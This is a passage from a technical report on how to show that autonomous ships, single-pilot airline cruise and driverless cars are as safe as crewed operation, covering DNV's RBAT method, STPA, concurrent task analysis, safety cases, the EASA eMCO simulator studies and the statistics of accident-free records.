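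A failure leads to an accident only under certain conditions, such as shallow water or nearby traffic. Exposure to such a condition is low if it lasts for less than 1% of the operating time in a phase, medium for 1 to 10%, and high above that. The result can depend on how the analysts define the phase. If a ship spends 30 minutes of a six-hour coastal leg in a narrow channel, its exposure to narrow water is 8%, or medium. If the analysts treat the channel as a separate phase, exposure is 100%, or high.

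The analysts then rate the worst credible outcome on a five-level scale, assuming that no safeguard works but that the ship obeys limits such as a maximum speed. For example, Kvinnesland and colleagues expect that under a five-knot limit in port, a collision with another ship would cause injuries but no deaths, while a collision with a rowing boat could still kill several people. The coastal ship could meet both ferries and kayaks in the channel, so its link failure belongs at the top level, "catastrophic".

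### Counting the safeguards

RBAT separates fault handling built into the failed system from safeguards outside it. Built-in fault handling might include the radio computer switching from the mobile network to a satellite by itself. An outside safeguard counts only if the analysts judge that it would prevent the accident, be available, survive the original failure and be independent of both that failure and the other safeguards. Any people involved must also have a realistic chance of doing their part.

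| Protection against the accident | Effectiveness rating |
|---|---|
| Little or none | Low |
| Built-in fault handling only | Moderate |
| One independent safeguard | Medium |
| Two independent safeguards | High |
| Three independent safeguards | Very high |
| Four or more independent safeguards | Extremely high |

The rules on independence are strict. A computer that supervises the failed function can normally get credit for only one safeguard. A person can take part in several, but only as many count as there are independent ways of detecting the problem. For the coastal ship, the analysis might look like this:

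| Possible safeguard | Credit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The navigation computer notices that no data is arriving, slows the ship and takes it out of the channel | Yes | It is separate from the radio computer |
| The navigation computer drops the anchor | No | It already has credit for leaving the channel |
| The operator notices the frozen picture and stops the ship by backup radio | Only if the backup has its own antenna, power supply and frequency | Otherwise one fault or one jammer could disable both radios |
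| The operator notices the frozen picture and telephones the ferry | No, if the backup radio has credit | Both depend on noticing the same picture |

The four ideas therefore yield at most two safeguards, for a rating of "high". Even this depends on the software being able to leave the channel without help. The developer gave the operator the decisions there because the traffic was difficult, so the developer would have to show that slowing down and leaving is much easier than a normal passage.

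### Ranking the risk and bringing in the crewed ship

RBAT uses a set of matrices to combine exposure, severity and the effectiveness of the safeguards into a risk rating of low, medium or high. The company must reduce a high risk whatever the cost. It must reduce a medium risk until the cost of reducing it further would be disproportionate to the benefit. It need not reduce a low risk. In an example by Kvinnesland and colleagues, a ship without a valid voyage plan has two creditable safeguards, but the risk is still medium. They describe this as quite typical.

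Analysts then check what happens if supervision changes. If a safeguard requires an operator to watch the ship continuously, it may no longer count when the same operator has two ships entering port at once. The company could stagger the arrivals or find a safeguard that does not need continuous attention. RBAT does not model several ships directly, so analysts have to consider separately that a mobile network failure could cut off the whole fleet.

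The analysts explicitly compare the scenario with conventional shipping only at the last step, and only for medium risks. If the scenario is equivalent to the same unsafe condition on a ship with a normal crew, the risk may be acceptable. The calculation doesn't use an accident rate for crewed ships.

This comparison works reasonably well for a fault such as a jammed rudder, which can happen on either ship. It works poorly for the loss of the radio link, because a crewed ship that loses contact with shore still has an officer on the bridge. A better counterpart to losing the link might be an officer falling asleep or collapsing, but crewed ships generally have a bridge alarm that calls a colleague if nobody responds to it. The assessors have to choose the counterpart, and their choice could decide whether the coastal ship passes.

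RBAT also doesn't calculate a ship's total risk. EMSA's *Framework for Generic Risk Assessment Tool for MASS Concepts* (2020) acknowledged that RBAT assessed each function separately and proposed exploring combined analyses later. A ship with 200 new risks could be more dangerous than a crewed ship even if each risk is low. RBAT is therefore better at finding missing safeguards than at demonstrating equivalent safety.

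### What the trials of RBAT found

EMSA's *Testing of RBAT on Specific Cases of MASS Concepts* (2022) describes trials on detailed concepts for three fleets in Norwegian waters: three uncrewed coastal cargo ships, ten small uncrewed passenger ferries, and three larger ferries with a crewed bridge and remotely controlled machinery. DNV's own specialists applied RBAT in workshops and concluded that it could identify the main challenges but needed changes to distinguish more accurately between levels of risk. Much of the later work went into judging whether safeguards were independent.

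DNV has since used RBAT in real projects. Hoem and Kvinnesland (2025) report in *RBAT Part 3 Method development* that analysing the safeguards was the hardest part of using the method, both in these projects and in the trials, and that they added a lot of guidance as a result.

In-house workshops can show that a method is usable, but they are weak evidence that its results are correct. A more demanding trial would have two teams assess the same ship independently, then compare their hazard rankings. Another would apply RBAT to a crewed ship with a known accident record and check whether the hazards it ranks highest are the ones that caused the accidents.

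### Accidents in which nothing breaks

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the idea that accidents can happen when every part works as its designers intended. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed it, and she and John Thomas describe four steps in their *STPA Handbook* (2018):

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** For the coastal ship, a loss might be a death on another vessel, and the hazard that the ship comes too close to one.
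2. **Draw the control structure.** The diagram shows who or what controls what, and what information comes back. The operator sends commands to the navigation software and receives video and alarms. The software in turn controls the thrusters.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts consider whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
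4. **Explain how each could happen.** Causes include missing or delayed information, a controller's mistaken picture of the situation, and a correct command that the equipment does not carry out.

Suppose the operator orders a turn to starboard to avoid a ferry just as the link drops. The radio stores the message and delivers it 40 seconds later, when the connection returns. By then the software has already avoided the ferry, and the late turn takes the ship across the ferry's bow. This happens even though the operator made a sensible decision, the radio worked as designed, and the software obeyed a valid command.

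A fault tree made up of "radio fails", "software fails" and "operator fails" leaves out this accident. An analyst could add it, but is unlikely to think of it by looking for broken parts. Analysts using STPA find it directly, because they have to consider what happens when each command arrives late. The analysis also suggests making commands expire after a few seconds and telling the operator when one expires.

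The same questions apply to the company's decisions. A supervisor who assigns one operator to two ships is also giving a command, and that command is unsafe if both ships will reach narrow channels at the same time.

RBAT uses some of these ideas, and its failure types closely resemble STPA's. But STPA alone does not rank the dangers or estimate how often they will occur. A longer list of unsafe commands for the uncrewed ship would not prove it more dangerous than a crewed one, since the analysts may have studied the uncrewed ship more closely.

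### Following the operator and the ship in parallel

Concurrent task analysis examines the order in which people and machines act. Ramos, Thieme, Utne and Mosleh developed it as part of their method for human-system interaction in autonomy, and applied it to collisions involving autonomous ships. Analysts first draw the sequence of events that could lead to an accident or a recovery. They then break each party's tasks into gathering information, deciding and acting. Finally, they connect the tasks wherever one party needs something from the other.

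For a lost link in the channel, the two sets of tasks might run like this:

| Time since the link dropped | Navigation software | Operator ashore |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Continues at normal speed | Sees a picture that looks normal |
| 20 seconds | Recognises the loss and begins to slow down | Still sees the last picture |
| 45 seconds | Moves towards the edge of the channel | Gets an alarm and checks the ship's last known course and speed |
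| 75 seconds | Continues slowly along the edge | Tells the ferry's captain that the ship is keeping its course and speed |

Both parties have done their jobs, but the ferry's captain now has false information and may plan a manoeuvre based on it. The analysis reveals the problem because the operator's task of informing other vessels depends on which fallback state the software chooses, and information about that choice has to cross the broken link. One remedy would be to set the ship's response for each stretch of the route in advance and display it ashore as soon as contact is lost. Porathe's proposal to run a copy of the ship's software ashore would serve the same purpose.

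The operator loses 45 seconds before the alarm sounds. A conventional task analysis of the operator could easily miss this delay, because it would probably begin at the alarm.

Hoem and Kvinnesland call RBAT the only method tailored to analysing the risks of autonomous and remotely operated ships. That is hard to reconcile with the work of Ramos and colleagues, which EMSA's framework cites as a source. The methods complement each other. RBAT covers a whole ship fairly quickly, while concurrent task analysis takes much more effort per scenario. A sensible developer would use RBAT to find the scenarios that depend most on people, then use concurrent task analysis on those.

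### What the analysts can miss

All these methods depend on the judgement of the people who apply them. In RBAT, a safeguard qualifies if the users feel confident that it meets the criteria. Early in a project they may know little about the equipment, so Kvinnesland and colleagues recommend caution in crediting safeguards. The level of detail also affects the result, because dividing a function into smaller parts may reveal more independent safeguards and lower its assessed risk. This can give insight into the design, but a developer who wants a better score also has a reason to keep dividing functions.

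Analysts also overlook hazards in functions that nobody has listed, but two teams working separately can get a rough idea of how many they have missed. If one finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together they have found 50 hazards, which leaves about 10 undiscovered. Ecologists use this calculation to estimate animal populations. It probably underestimates the number of hazards here, because experts with similar training tend to find and miss the same ones.

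Safeguards are often less independent than they look. In the fault-tree example, the ship needed help it could not get on 2 passages in 10,000. Suppose that one link failure in ten comes from a power fault that also blinds the ship's cameras, so that the software always needs help. The figure becomes

10,000 × 0.02 × (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 22

The ship is in trouble 11 times as often, although the overall reliability of the radio has not changed. RBAT's rules should identify a shared power supply if someone has drawn it on the diagram. They are weaker on shared people, because they let one operator take part in several credited safeguards if the means of detection differ. An operator who is ill or busy with another ship may be unable to carry out any of those safeguards.

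Simulators have a similar weakness because they contain only what their builders chose to include. A simulated link may either work or fail completely, whereas a real one might carry short status messages while the video freezes, so the software never registers a loss of contact. Running a million simulated passages would not expose this problem. If 2% of real passages involve something the simulator lacks, and the ship gets into trouble on one in 50 of those, it will get into trouble on at least one passage in 2,500, however good the simulated results are.

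The developer can reduce this gap by recording the actual radio link in the channel while a crew is still aboard, then replaying the recordings in the simulator. If a certain kind of failure doesn't occur in 300 passages, the developer can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 1% per passage. That is useful but far from proof that the failure never happens.

### Precise numbers and the need for a decision

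RBAT originally multiplied the frequency of a failure by the probability that recovery would fail and by the severity of the outcome. DNV later dropped the frequency. Hoem and Kvinnesland explain that experts working on the method considered probabilities unsuitable for failures that result from flawed work, such as programming errors and incomplete requirements. Engineers can estimate how often a type of pump breaks by counting past breakdowns. But a programming error is present from the start and stays hidden until particular circumstances trigger it, and engineers can't count how often those circumstances occur without knowing what they are.

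This is a strong argument against claiming, before the ship has sailed, that "the software will cause 0.3 collisions per 10,000 voyages". It is a less convincing reason to leave out frequency altogether. A link that drops every day needs better safeguards than one that drops once in ten years, and the developer can measure how often its link drops. RBAT does let users argue from probabilities in special cases if they document the reasons.

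Regulators have to approve or reject a design. EMSA wanted a common tool because, without specific rules for autonomous ships, each national authority might interpret the requirement for a safe alternative design differently and accept a different level of safety. In 2023, the European Commission's *Union submission to the 107th session*, a draft for IMO's safety committee, proposed using RBAT to assess equivalence. RBAT's coloured risk levels give authorities a common rule, but two authorities will reach the same decision only if their experts also give credit for the same safeguards.

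An authority can set a decision rule without knowing how safe the system will be by calculating how well its safeguards must work. Suppose that crewed ships have 10 accidents per 10,000 voyages and the developer allows lost links to cause no more than one. If the link drops on one voyage in 50, or 200 times in 10,000 voyages, the safeguards may fail in at most one drop out of 200. The authority can then ask for evidence that they meet this limit. About 600 deliberate disconnections without a failure would give 95% confidence that they do, and a developer could carry out these tests with a crew aboard. The tests would have to include slow and partial losses as well as sudden, complete ones. This method does not estimate the probability of unknown software errors, so the requirement for independent safeguards should remain.

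### Recording the claim in a safety case

The developer brings this material together in the safety case, which divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. The main claim should name the route, the crewed ships it refers to, the people at risk and the measure of harm. The part dealing with the radio link might include these entries:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would reopen the claim |
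|---|---|---|---|
| The ship recognises every dangerous loss of contact within 20 seconds | Deliberate disconnections and replayed recordings | The recordings cover the kinds of loss that occur in the channel | A new kind of loss, or a change to the mobile network |
| The software can leave the channel without help | Simulations and trials in traffic | Traffic stays within the approved limits | A new ferry route or a software update |
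| The operator can stop the ship by backup radio | Timed exercises with the planned number of ships | The two radios share no equipment and one jammer cannot block both | A new radio, or another ship for the same operator |
| A lost link adds no more risk to other vessels than the developer has allowed for it | The link's failure rate and the results above | The accident rate for crewed ships is about right | Better accident data or more frequent link failures |

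RBAT supplies much of the content. Kvinnesland and colleagues treat the operational limits, the credited safeguards and the assumptions as safety requirements, because the analysis may be invalid if any of them is wrong. They keep a separate list of actions for ideas they have not yet credited. In their voyage-plan example, the analysts assume that errors cannot spread between the planning and navigation computers through shared memory or processing time. If this is false, they have to examine what the two computers have in common before relying on the result.

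The company that writes the safety case usually wants approval, so it may look harder for supporting evidence than for problems. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's report on the official inquiry, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire hazard. Those responsible had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for so long. The coastal ship's developer could make a similar mistake by assuming that a familiar hull and engine make the whole ship equivalent to a crewed one. An independent reviewer should therefore have the time and authority to argue against the safety case, starting with the assumptions that would do the most damage if wrong.

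## Can one pilot in the cruise be as safe as two?

In aviation, researchers have already tried to assess whether a system would be equally safe before it enters service. Aircraft manufacturers proposed having one pilot fly the cruise alone while the other sleeps, with the same overall safety as today's two-pilot crews. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of the proposal and published the results in June 2025. In the study's *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Zon and Roelen (2025) conclude that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

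### What the manufacturers proposed

European rules require two pilots in large airliners. On very long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting. The proposal aims to reduce the number of extra pilots. Pilots already fly alone for short periods, for example when a colleague takes "controlled rest", a cockpit nap of up to 45 minutes followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly.

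The proposal, called extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), would leave one pilot alone for much longer. In the version the researchers tested, the resting pilot could be off duty for up to 150 minutes, including time to wake up and get a briefing. The autopilot had to be on, with no serious faults or bad weather expected. If a problem became too much for one person, the lone pilot would call the other back early.

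### How the researchers compared one pilot with two

The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led the work, and DLR in Germany ran the simulator experiments. The team first described how two pilots fly today, grouping the pilots' work into four tasks: coordinating the flight, controlling the aircraft's movement, managing its path and handling emergencies. Zon and Roelen then went through 25 scenarios, such as a fuel leak or a sick passenger, and asked what would change if one pilot were asleep.

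In the fuel-leak scenario, for example, it may not be clear at first where the leak is. Two pilots can check each other's diagnosis before acting on it. A lone pilot has to diagnose the leak without help until the sleeping colleague has had time to wake up. Zon and Roelen therefore conclude that one pilot can be as safe as two in this scenario only if a system or procedure takes over the checking.

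This baseline describes what each pilot does but contains no accident rates. Comparing single-pilot cruise with it can therefore show which safeguards disappear, as a function-by-function test of equivalence does, but not how much the total risk changes.

The team also interviewed manufacturers, reviewed research on sleep, fatigue and illness, and collected new evidence from pilots:

| Evidence | Participants | Subject |
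|---|---|---|
| Online survey | About 6,300 pilots, of whom 4,161 gave information on incapacitation or impairment | Illness and fatigue in flight |
| Airbus A350 simulator in Munich | 9 crews (18 pilots) | A sick passenger and a double hydraulic failure |
| Airbus A320 simulator in Braunschweig | 5 crews (10 pilots) | Sleep, fatigue, boredom and an engine fire |

Neither experiment included crews who flew the same scenario with both pilots on duty throughout, so the researchers could not establish how many of the problems they observed would also have occurred with an ordinary crew.

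### Losing the second pilot's check

Cross-checking means that one pilot checks the other's actions and decisions. Zon and Roelen call it one of the cornerstones of flying with two pilots. Software could do some of this checking for predictable tasks, but they found nothing that could do it for every task and decision. In ten of the 25 scenarios, they conclude that one pilot would be as safe as two only if something replaced the missing check.

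In the A350 experiment, for example, a passenger became ill on a simulated flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025, *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*). The cabin crew called the lone pilot four times over 25 minutes. The passenger first felt dizzy, then lost consciousness, then seemed to recover, and finally needed a hospital as soon as possible. Meanwhile, the weather at Lisbon, the most obvious place to land, worsened until the airport closed.

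Three lone pilots chose a new destination before their colleagues returned. Two of the choices still seemed sound when both pilots reviewed them. The third pilot overlooked the closure and headed for Lisbon. He or she discovered the mistake only when the two pilots went through the facts and options together. They changed the destination to Faro, which added only a few minutes to the flight. If they had noticed the mistake during the approach, the workload could have been much higher.

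A second pilot clearly helped to correct this error, but that does not show that being alone caused it. In another crew, the captain also chose Lisbon at first, after returning to the cockpit, because he had missed the notice. Ordinary crews might overlook such a notice just as often but correct the mistake sooner.

### When to call for help

Safety also depends on when the lone pilot calls the other back from rest. In the sick-passenger scenario, four of the nine pilots did so after the first or second call from the cabin. The other five waited until the doctor asked for an immediate landing. Those who called early tended to have less work to do alone and more time to discuss the situation.

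On a real flight, a lone pilot could feel more pressure to delay asking for help. Interrupting one rest period disrupts the plan for the others, and some pilots said they would probably have waited longer outside the simulator. If airlines could schedule longer duty periods because of the planned rest, interrupting that rest might even force the aircraft to land before reaching its destination.

Pilots flying alone were not always overworked. In the sick-passenger scenario, the median rating for mental demand, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 3.0 before the second pilot rejoined the work and 4.0 afterwards. The hydraulic failures were more demanding, with medians of 7.9 before and 6.8 afterwards. Individual ratings in that scenario ranged from 0 to 10, so some pilots evidently coped easily, but the procedure also has to work for pilots who find the situation difficult.

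### Waking up to an emergency

Sleep inertia is the grogginess and slower thinking people experience just after waking. Zon and Roelen report that it can last up to 35 minutes, which is longer than the 20 minutes Rødseth and colleagues allowed for a sleeping ship's crew to respond.

The figure of 35 minutes comes from laboratory studies of healthy adults, who did tasks that were not specific to flying. The DLR researcher Dorothee Fischer told a workshop in February 2024 that none of the studies in the team's review had tested pilots, according to Ferraiuolo (2024), in *Second Stakeholder Engagement Workshop Minutes of the Meeting*. These studies show that people think less clearly after sleep, but not which cockpit tasks become unsafe or for how long.

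Pilots may not keep to a fixed waiting period, though it seems a simple solution. In the A350 experiment, the returning pilot had to spend 15 minutes observing, without operating anything or taking part in decisions. Niedermeier and Buch recorded that the returning pilot broke this rule in 11 of the 18 runs. Several participants considered the rule artificial, especially when the captain had to sit and watch.

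The returning pilots had waited in a briefing room or a coffee bar instead of sleeping, so they had little reason to feel they needed the recovery time. But groggy pilots may not follow the rule either, because people judge their own sleep inertia poorly. An airline therefore cannot safely let returning pilots decide when they are ready, and it cannot assume they will obey a fixed limit in an emergency.

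Fischer suggested at the workshop that pilots might be able to do one task safely two minutes after returning and another only after ten. Rules that set a separate time for each task would be easier to follow, because they would give the returning pilot something useful to do. The pilot might read out a checklist at first and help choose an airport later. Researchers would have to measure how soon pilots can do each task safely, including after waking from deep sleep at night.

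### The engine-fire test

The most favourable result comes from the A320 experiment, in which the resting pilots really slept (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025, *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*). Crews arrived at three in the morning after less than four hours' sleep on average. The captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the other cockpit seat.

For three crews, an airport closure ended the rest after 67 minutes, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the full 150 minutes and had the same fire 40 minutes afterwards, when sleep inertia should have worn off. The team measured the average time from the start of the fire to each step:

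| Step | Rest cut short (3 crews) | Rest ended as planned (2 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the engine to idle | 0.5 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| Push the engine's fire button | 1.0 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| Release the first extinguisher | 1.2 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| Release the second extinguisher | 2.0 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Fire warning clears | 6.1 minutes | 2.3 minutes |

The crews with a newly woken pilot were about as fast as the other crews at the urgent steps. The large difference in the last row comes mostly from one crew that took 11 minutes on a step Fischer and colleagues do not consider time-critical. On this evidence, a recently woken first officer does not necessarily slow a crew down.

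However, one of the three woken pilots did not feel fit to act. The captain did both jobs and checked his own work as well as he could, so that crew's times are weak evidence of how well a newly woken pilot performs. The woken pilot took full part in only the other two crews.

The timing also favoured the resting pilots, who were already awake when the fire started, on average for about four minutes in the two crews with usable sleep recordings. They had woken from light sleep, and in the morning, when sleep inertia tends to be milder than at night. The experiment mainly measured speed, but sleep inertia generally affects accuracy more.

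Zon and Roelen report no difference between a fire during a one-pilot segment and a fire outside one. That wording could mislead, because all five crews had flown a one-pilot segment, and the experiment compared only an interrupted rest with a completed one. Even for that comparison, finding no difference among five crews is weak evidence that none exists.

### Staying alert alone

Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, which Zon and Roelen give as 80% of crews. With only five crews, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 99%. Several captains believed they had briefly nodded off, and one said that a tired, bored pilot at the controls might be a bigger problem than the one who had just woken up.

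The experiment may have made the captains more tired than they would be on a real flight. They had slept little beforehand and could not use coffee or food to stay alert. They also moved around and talked on the radio less than they wanted, to avoid waking the first officer. Without a two-pilot comparison, Fischer and colleagues could not separate the effect of being alone from that of being awake for a long time. But tired pilots fly early in the morning, so the result is relevant even if the exact percentage means little.

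The sleeping pilot should benefit from the rest, but the evidence was mixed. The two first officers who had the full rest period slept for 99 minutes on average. Afterwards, one was noticeably less tired than his captain, while the other reported the same fatigue as his captain. The benefit may take about an hour to appear, and the team stopped measuring before then.

### Noticing that the pilot is unwell

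Someone in the next seat can easily notice when a pilot collapses. Subtle incapacitation is harder to recognise because the pilot may still be sitting upright but be confused or half asleep. In a 1971 simulator study by Harper and colleagues, pilots took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to notice that a colleague was feigning subtle incapacitation. Zon and Roelen use that performance as the standard that a replacement for the second pilot would have to match.

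They considered several replacements:

- **Cameras and eye trackers** can pick up signs of drowsiness, such as how long the eyes stay closed. Sunglasses and changing light may make them unreliable.
- **Sensors on the body** can measure the heart or brain, but pilots are unlikely to accept wearing them.
- **Software that looks for illogical commands** cannot detect much during the cruise, when a pilot may have no reason to touch the controls for a long time.
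- **A button that the pilot has to press regularly**, like those on trains, could interfere with other work and set off false alarms.
- **Visits by the cabin crew** could reveal a collapse or drowsiness, but cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

The project found no single instrument that measures every aspect of incapacitation. Visits by a flight attendant would also be a slow way to detect it. If the attendant looks in every 15 minutes and the pilot is equally likely to become ill at any moment, the average delay is 7.5 minutes, assuming the attendant notices on the first visit. That is five times as long as in the 1971 study.

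Subtle impairment seems to be fairly common. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, use the survey to estimate that pilots notice it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, it would occur in about one of every 200 2.5-hour segments. But the survey did not define the term, and many of the cases were probably fatigue. Pilots who had seen a colleague impaired may also have been more likely to respond.

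They also cite American accident data for 1980 to 1989, in which airline pilots became incapacitated 51 times and the other pilot landed safely each time. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases, all on single-pilot flights, and 32 deaths. The contrast shows how valuable a second pilot can be, but it overstates the danger of a one-pilot cruise because the second pilot is still aboard, though asleep. Accident data may also leave out lone pilots who became ill and recovered in time.

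Even a perfect detector would not fully replace an alert colleague, who can take control immediately, because a sleeping pilot first has to wake up and recover from sleep inertia. The aircraft must be able to fly safely without a pilot in the meantime. The autopilot can probably do this in an uneventful cruise, but the danger would be much greater if the pilot became incapacitated during another emergency.

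### Fifteen seconds to put on a mask

If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can act effectively for only about 15 to 30 seconds. In that time, a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask. Zon and Roelen say it is unclear whether 15 seconds is enough. The pilot at the controls might put on a mask and descend safely, but would have no backup if the other pilot passed out.

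The lone pilot also cannot go to the toilet. Healthy pilots average a little more than two hours between visits, but the planned segment lasts two and a half. Medical conditions can make the need more frequent or impossible to control. If the lone pilot cannot wait for the other to become fully alert after waking, neither is fully fit to fly. Participants in the A320 experiment considered more than two hours without a break nearly impossible, and most wanted a shorter segment.

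Other scenarios caused less concern. Before the rest period, the pilots can agree how to avoid known bad weather, and the lone pilot can carry out the plan. A small deviation from the planned heading or altitude usually leaves time to diagnose the cause. The A320 experiment revealed no particular problem with handing back duties after a completed rest period, though only two crews reached that point.

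### "Not shown to be equivalent" and "shown to be less safe"

A manufacturer who claims that a one-pilot cruise is no more dangerous than today's operation needs good evidence, and so does a critic who claims that it is more dangerous. The study provides good evidence for neither claim. Niedermeier and Buch warn that they tested too few crews to estimate how often any hazard would occur, and nobody calculated a total accident rate.

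In an unmodified aircraft, a cruise with one pilot asleep would probably be more dangerous than one with two alert pilots. It removes the cross-check and delays the detection of illness, and the researchers found no adequate replacement for either safeguard. This is an inference from the missing safeguards, and the study did not measure the size of the difference.

Better rest could in principle make up for some of the added risk. Suppose the cruise contributes 1 unit of risk and the landing 5. If flying alone doubles the cruise risk, but better-rested pilots reduce the landing risk by a fifth, the total stays at 6. Zon and Roelen could not determine whether pilots would be less tired. The argument fails for flights that now carry a third pilot, because their crews can already rest and the change would remove a pilot who can help.

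The question is also harder to answer because manufacturers disclosed little about their systems. They told the researchers that the new aircraft would monitor the pilot, but did not explain how the system works or how well it detects incapacitation. They also gave no details of the systems that would support briefings before and after the rest. The simulator crews therefore flew in existing cockpits, using procedures the researchers had developed.

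A future cockpit might perform much better, so the study cannot rule out a safe one-pilot cruise. The conclusion that equivalence remains unproven still holds despite the missing details, because the company seeking approval must supply the evidence. Zon and Roelen even assumed in the proposal's favor that the aircraft would avoid other traffic automatically and start an emergency descent by itself if it lost pressure, although they could not test these features.

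Manufacturers may have good commercial reasons for keeping designs secret, or may not have finished them. Without revealing how the software works, they could still let an independent laboratory test a monitoring system and publish how many cases it detects, how quickly, and how often it raises false alarms.

### How unions and manufacturers responded

Pilots' unions opposed the idea before the results came out. At the 2024 workshop, Juan Carlos Lozano of the international pilots' federation IFALPA asked how the team could judge the risk of incapacitation without including it in the simulator scenarios. He also pointed out that licensing rules would allow a first officer with minimal experience to fly alone, and suggested testing that as the worst case. The A350 experiment did not test this case, since its lone pilots had between 3,200 and 15,000 flight hours.

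Simons and Maher (2025), in a medical paper on the website of the American pilots' union ALPA, raise many of the same concerns as the EASA study. They consider monitoring systems unavailable or too unreliable, and argue that data from long flights with extra pilots cannot predict how alert a lone pilot will be. Their support is not entirely independent, because Simons also helped review the fatigue research for the EASA study in *Report on pilot fatigue and human performance* (Marsman, Karwal and Simons, 2024).

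The manufacturers in the consultation, including Airbus, Dassault and Embraer, argued that advanced aircraft systems, together with new procedures and training, could make a one-pilot cruise possible. Embraer's representative at the 2024 workshop asked whether results from Airbus simulators would apply to other aircraft, and whether pilots could fall asleep on demand. In the A320 experiment, the four resting pilots with usable recordings fell asleep within 20 minutes, but they had arrived short of sleep.

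The public had little chance to question the findings directly. The team had planned a public closing event for at least 50 people, but it became a restricted online meeting with 28 participants (Ferraiuolo, 2025, *Final report on stakeholder engagement*). EASA decided that the researchers should not present the project at public events because the subject was too sensitive. EASA did publish the reports, so outsiders could see how small the experiments were.

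### Testing new cockpits with both pilots awake

EASA accepted the conclusion for current cockpit designs, within the limits of the research. As of June 2026, it planned to focus its rulemaking on new cockpit technology for two-pilot flights. This "smart cockpit" technology would reduce the pilots' workload, monitor their alertness and detect incapacitation. EASA would consider flights with fewer pilots only after the technology had proved beneficial in normal operation.

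This order is sensible because the second pilot remains available if the technology fails. It also lets engineers compare the technology with a human pilot. At the survey's rate of two cases per 1,000 hours, pilots in a fleet that flew 100,000 hours would notice an impaired colleague about 200 times. Engineers could check how many of those cases the system also detected, and whether it detected them sooner than the pilot did.

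But researchers cannot learn everything about flying alone from two-pilot flights. Pilots who have someone to talk to may stay more alert, and a colleague may correct an error before the software can catch it. Airlines could gather some of the missing evidence during today's controlled rest, when one pilot naps while the other flies, by recording how alert the flying pilot stays and how well the other resumes work. This evidence would cover only short naps.

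## Showing equivalence from operating records

Once a fleet is in service, its operator can compare its accident rate with the baseline. This is the most direct evidence of equivalent safety. But serious accidents are so rare that even a large fleet may need years of operation before the comparison is informative, and a small fleet can seem equivalent only because it has not travelled far enough to reveal a difference.

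### What a record without deaths proves

If deaths occur independently at a rate of *λ* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e<sup>−*λn*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which so clean a record would have had only a 5% chance:

e<sup>−*λn*</sup> = 0.05, so *λ* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a fleet has driven 100 million miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that it kills fewer than 3 people per 100 million miles. American drivers killed about 1.09 over the same distance, so this record is too short to show that the fleet is as safe. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that showing this takes 275 million miles without a death.

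The calculation comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), the RAND report that first set out the problem for automated cars. It concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover 275 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, they would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, enough for about 96 deaths, which would take 400 years. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on an engineering mailing list, points out that 100,000 cars driven an hour a day could cover that distance in 14 years, but a company would have that many cars on the road only after releasing them.

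The requirement grows with every death:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show parity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 5 | 965 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

A fleet that is safer than human drivers can easily fail the shortest test, which is to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet with half the death rate of human drivers has only a 22% chance of passing. For an 80% chance, it would need a longer test of about 1.8 billion miles that allows some deaths.

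Commoner outcomes need much less driving. The next table uses human crash rates that Waymo publishes for the cities where it operates.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no such crashes | Miles for an 80% chance of passing at half the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.21 | 14 million | 93 million |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 12 million |
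| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 5.2 million |

Comparing injury crash rates can produce a result hundreds of times sooner than comparing death rates. Injury crashes are a useful early sign, but a car that avoids most minor collisions at junctions could still have a rare fault that kills people at higher speeds.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show equivalence

Let *ρ* be the new system's accident rate divided by the old one's. Statisticians can test three different claims about it:

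| Test | Claim | The 95% confidence interval for *ρ* must |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | The two rates differ | Exclude 1 |
| Superiority | The new system is safer | Lie entirely below 1 |
| Non-inferiority | The new system is worse by less than a margin *δ* | Lie entirely below 1 + *δ* |

Suppose crewed ships again have 10 accidents per 10,000 voyages, and a group of uncrewed ships has 5 accidents in 3,000 voyages, where crewed ships would be expected to have about 3. The interval for *ρ* runs from 0.5 to 3.9, so the difference is not statistically significant. The data fit a fleet that is twice as safe as crewed ships about as well as one that is nearly four times as dangerous. If a company could claim equivalence whenever it found no significant difference, it could succeed most easily by collecting very little data. A non-inferiority test is harder to pass with little data.

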